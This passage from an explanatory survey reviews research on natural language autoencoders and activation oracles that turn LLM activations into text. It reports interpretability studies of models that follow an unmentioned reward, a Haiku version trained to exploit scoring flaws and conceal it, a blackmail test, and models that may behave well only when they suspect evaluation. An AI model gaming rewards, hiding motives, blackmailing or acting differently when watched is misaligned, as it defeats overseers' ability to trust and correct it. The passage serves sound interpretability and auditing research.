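where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A system that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

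A score of 0.7 means that a few sentences conveyed a lot of information, but it doesn't mean that 70% of the claims in the description are true. The formula only compares vectors, and it gives little weight to anything that barely changes them. Suppose 95% of the variation in a layer comes from the topic and style of the text, and 5% from whether the model represents the situation as a possible test. A description that conveyed topic and style perfectly but didn't mention a test could score 0.95.

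The score is also a poor way to compare models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers had reason to expect in the activation. Within a single model, results on these tests generally rose with the variance explained, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on classification questions.

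### Editing a description to change the output

To test whether the model uses what a description mentions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and fed the change back into the model.

They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$. Then they added it to the model's activation at the line break:

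$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan for the rhyme.

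Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewards even numbers. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the descriptions of the model's activations at the end of that line. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in these descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the edited and original versions. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did.

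The edit didn't contain the answer, so it must have affected something that comes before the model's choice of a number. But the preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and it apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

### Hidden codes and invented details

The penalty doesn't rule out a subtler code, in which readable English carries extra information through word choice or order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the reconstructor relied on a code, these edits should have ruined the reconstruction. The edits lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The reconstructor apparently relies mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

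Rewriting a description to make it coherent hurt reconstruction much more. The researchers consider this unsurprising, because the rewrite removes contradictory claims and therefore information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing them hurts reconstruction, some false claims were probably helping it.

The descriptions often contain false claims. The one for the couplet included a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary text and compare each one with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

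The NLA's claims about the theme of a text are right more often than its claims about names, quotations or other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the text, as this one was. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

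All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme or hiding a mistake can't be checked this way, because there is no text to compare it with.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that such a claim is true. The reconstructor can succeed if the text identifies which activation the verbalizer received, even if the text doesn't explain what that activation does in the model.

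They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then makes a claim about the state's role, that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. If the list is enough to locate the activation, deleting the claim does not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as much as the new words move the vector.

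The main example is the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku 3.5 answers through an internal representation of Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. Suppose the reconstructor recovers only what the two phrases have in common. The table adds an invented description that is false.

| Description | What the reconstructor recovers | Account of how the model got there |
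|---|---|---|
| The state where Dallas is | Texas | Right: it started from Dallas |
| The Lone Star State | Texas | None |
| Texas, because the user lives there | Texas | Wrong |

All three would get the same score, but experiments on the model could distinguish them. If the model works from the city in the question, replacing Dallas with Oakland should change the state, and telling the model that the user lives in Ohio should not. Anthropic researchers ran a related test on the next step, replacing the representation of Texas with one of California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This confirmed that the model uses the state to find the capital.

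The example is idealised, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. A real activation contains much more than Texas, so the phrases wouldn't produce identical vectors. "The state where Dallas is" is also a rather thin explanation, because only a reader who knows the question can see why Dallas matters. But the objection to the score still holds, because a difference between two reconstructions would reflect which vectors the phrases produce, not whether they describe the model correctly.

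One could reply that "rabbit" and "rewarded" did more than label the activations, because changing them in the descriptions altered the model's rhyme or number. Šekrst and Geld answer that each new word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation there. The word therefore does identify a state, but in these experiments steering, not the reconstruction score, established whether the state has the role the description gives it.

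This answer is right about the score, but it also implies that an NLA makes a real test of a description possible. The rhyme experiment is evidence that the activation at the line break helps determine how the next line ends. The reward experiment shows less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence of the model's belief about what is rewarded, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. The original state could then be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since steering would affect all three in the same way.

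When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, which suggests that the training favours truth. Šekrst and Geld dispute this too. Losing a false claim related to the text hurt more than losing an unrelated false one, which they say is what one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text, since true claims are usually the closest. If the training penalised false claims, their rate should have dropped, and it didn't. The trends were noisy, and every deleted claim was about the input, so the experiment didn't test claims like "softening bad news".

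Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report identifying and characterising claims separately. To check a characterising claim, a researcher would edit it and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the vector doesn't change, the score provides no support for the claim, which should be marked as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. Researchers would then routinely do what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for rabbits and rewards. Someone would still have to work out what each claim implies, which is harder for "the model suspects a test" than for a claim about a rhyme.

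### Reading the activation or rewriting the text

A verbalizer's description might contain no information about the model beyond the text the model was processing. Researchers first studied this problem in activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation instead of writing a free description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer such questions and found that they could recover information that was absent from the input but had been put into a model by fine-tuning.

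In about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle has to predict words just before or after the activation. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post about the same work, compares this task to language-model pre-training because it needs no labelled data. But the task also teaches the oracle to reconstruct nearby text, which Jakkli and colleagues (2026) call text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Suppose a model has just written about modular arithmetic and is about to change its answer. If the oracle outputs "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic", it may have detected the uncertainty, or recovered the words "modular arithmetic" and guessed the rest.

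Jakkli and colleagues used 25 pairs of problems to distinguish between the two possibilities. One version of a problem might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. The model's reasoning about these problems contained 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either version. The oracle received activations from the same words in both versions, so only the state of the model differed. It classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

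The oracle did no better at predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it. It kept answering 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was −8369. When the researchers changed a model's earlier reasoning but kept the words at the tested position the same, every time the oracle correctly updated its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before that position.

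An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations. When asked what the Chinese model Qwen3 was withholding about censored topics, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the same study, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

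Oracles do get some information from activations. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very slightly towards the concept of pirates, its text looked almost unchanged. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the text did not. Still, the earlier benchmarks were too easy. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) replaced verbalizers with a procedure that rebuilds the input text from the activations, then has a language model answer questions about that text. This did as well as the standard verbalizer setup on half the tasks. A later version, *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, reports that verbalizers can succeed on such benchmarks with no access to the target model's internals.

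NLAs could have the same weakness, since their warm start uses summaries of the preceding text. Their descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA can't copy the whole input, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of informativeness. The tests can therefore show that one NLA is better than another, but not that an NLA finds anything in the activation beyond what is in the text.

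### Secrets that are not in the text

Better evidence comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used copies of four open models, each copy fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never say it. They asked each copy for its secret, using prompts that contained none of the three words, and read its activations with the original model's verbalizer, which had never been trained on the copies.

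Three copies of a model, each with its own secret, received exactly the same text. The verbalizer's descriptions named the copy's own secret at 12% to 25% of the prompt's token positions, and another copy's secret at 2.8% at most. A verbalizer that only rewrote the text would have described all three copies in the same way.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalizers vectors that came from no text at all. They took word analogies of the form "man is to king as woman is to queen", recorded the activations for the first three words, and computed

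$$h_{\text{king}}-h_{\text{man}}+h_{\text{woman}}.$$

With activations from the words' own positions, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the missing fourth word, here "queen". The subtracted word almost never appeared. Even for analogies in which the activation of the third word, here "woman", never led the verbalizer to the answer on its own, the combined vector did so in 77% to 82% of descriptions.

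These experiments answer the text inversion objection, at least for NLAs and single words, but not Šekrst and Geld's objection. Naming a secret shows that the activation encodes it, but not how the model uses it to produce a hint.

### Separating the reading from the answer

When an activation oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it misread the activation or reasoned badly about what it read. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use a separate model for each step. The first turns the activation back into text without access to any question. The second answers questions from that text alone, so a person can check what information it had.

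Their example is a sentence about an awards ceremony with a particular date and host. A verbalizer may say only that a ceremony took place, or invent a different host. To discourage both errors, Zhao and colleagues sampled several reconstructions of each text and trained the first model to prefer the better ones. A reconstruction was good if it could be used to answer questions about the gist and details correctly, and if it contained the same names and numbers as the original. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. In the last two rows, Qwen3 4B writes the text.

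| Method | Gist | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Strongest earlier verbalizer | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| New method before preference training | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| New method after preference training | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The gain comes from the preference training, since splitting the jobs did worse on its own than the earlier methods. A drawback is that more than a third of the final outputs were highly repetitive. The texts were also short, at 64 tokens or fewer, and the comparison didn't include NLAs. More fundamentally, Zhao and colleagues make text inversion the goal. Their method describes the model's input more accurately, but it isn't designed to show what the model computed from it.

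Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, separate proposing a description from scoring it. Earlier methods can rank single tokens by how strongly an activation promotes them, so for a question whose answer is "event horizon", they may show "black" but can't show "black hole". In the new method, the model is given the original prompt and extends highly ranked tokens into candidate phrases. It then processes each phrase in a fixed, unrelated prompt, and the resulting activations become the phrase's vector. The score is how well this vector agrees with the original activation, so sounding plausible in context doesn't raise a phrase's score.

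Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 questions that require an unstated intermediate concept. Averaged over five models, the method placed the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of questions, depending on which token ranking it started from. An earlier method that uses a fixed list of concepts did so for 21.7%. When the researchers themselves added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for at least 80% of questions, so most failures happened because the concept was missing from the candidates.

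Each phrase has its own vector, so researchers can also swap one concept for another inside the model, and these swaps shifted the answers in the expected direction. This is close to the check that Šekrst and Geld ask for. The drawback is that the output is a ranked list of short phrases, each tied to a direction, which reintroduces something like a unit.

Improving the oracles themselves has helped less so far. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training data designed to prevent text inversion modestly reduced vagueness and invented content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them further on questions and answers. These did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations, but earlier training in recovering the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute. Rewording a question could shift an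 oracle's score by about 10 points in either direction. The researchers find an oracle's invented claims harder to spot than an NLA's, because the oracle can base a plausible story on the question.

### What a reader can predict from the text

A neuron explanation such as "days of the week" is a prediction about how the neuron will respond to any text. An NLA's description covers one activation, at one token and one layer. A new text produces a new activation, which needs its own description, so an audit like Huang and colleagues' has no general claim to test.

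A description can still help predict what the model is about to do. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied in Russian, and before the prompt contained any obvious cue. The researchers found the same pattern in transcripts with four other languages. They guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the answers. The descriptions didn't prove this, but they helped the researchers find such data.

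NLAs also helped in an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide this. AI agents with access to an NLA could identify the underlying motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When the researchers trained an NLA at a later layer of the same model, though, its descriptions mentioned specific flaws that the model exploited but not the scoring system.

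A description that doesn't mention something is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. In three of the four datasets that Torrielli and colleagues studied, only 1% to 30% of positions produced a description about the threat they were looking for. Reading 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, was nearly as good as reading all of them on three datasets, but it missed about a fifth of the successes on the fourth, which contained lies. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA missed this even at tokens right next to the remark.

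Outside that test, descriptions often mentioned an evaluation when the model's own words did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and measured the share of transcripts with at least one description that mentioned an evaluation. This share exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions it was 4%. The share tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

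The model must therefore represent something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief that it is being tested. An auditor needs to know which it is, because a model that believes it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. The auditor can't tell from the phrase "safety evaluation context" in a description what the model would do if it thought the situation was real.
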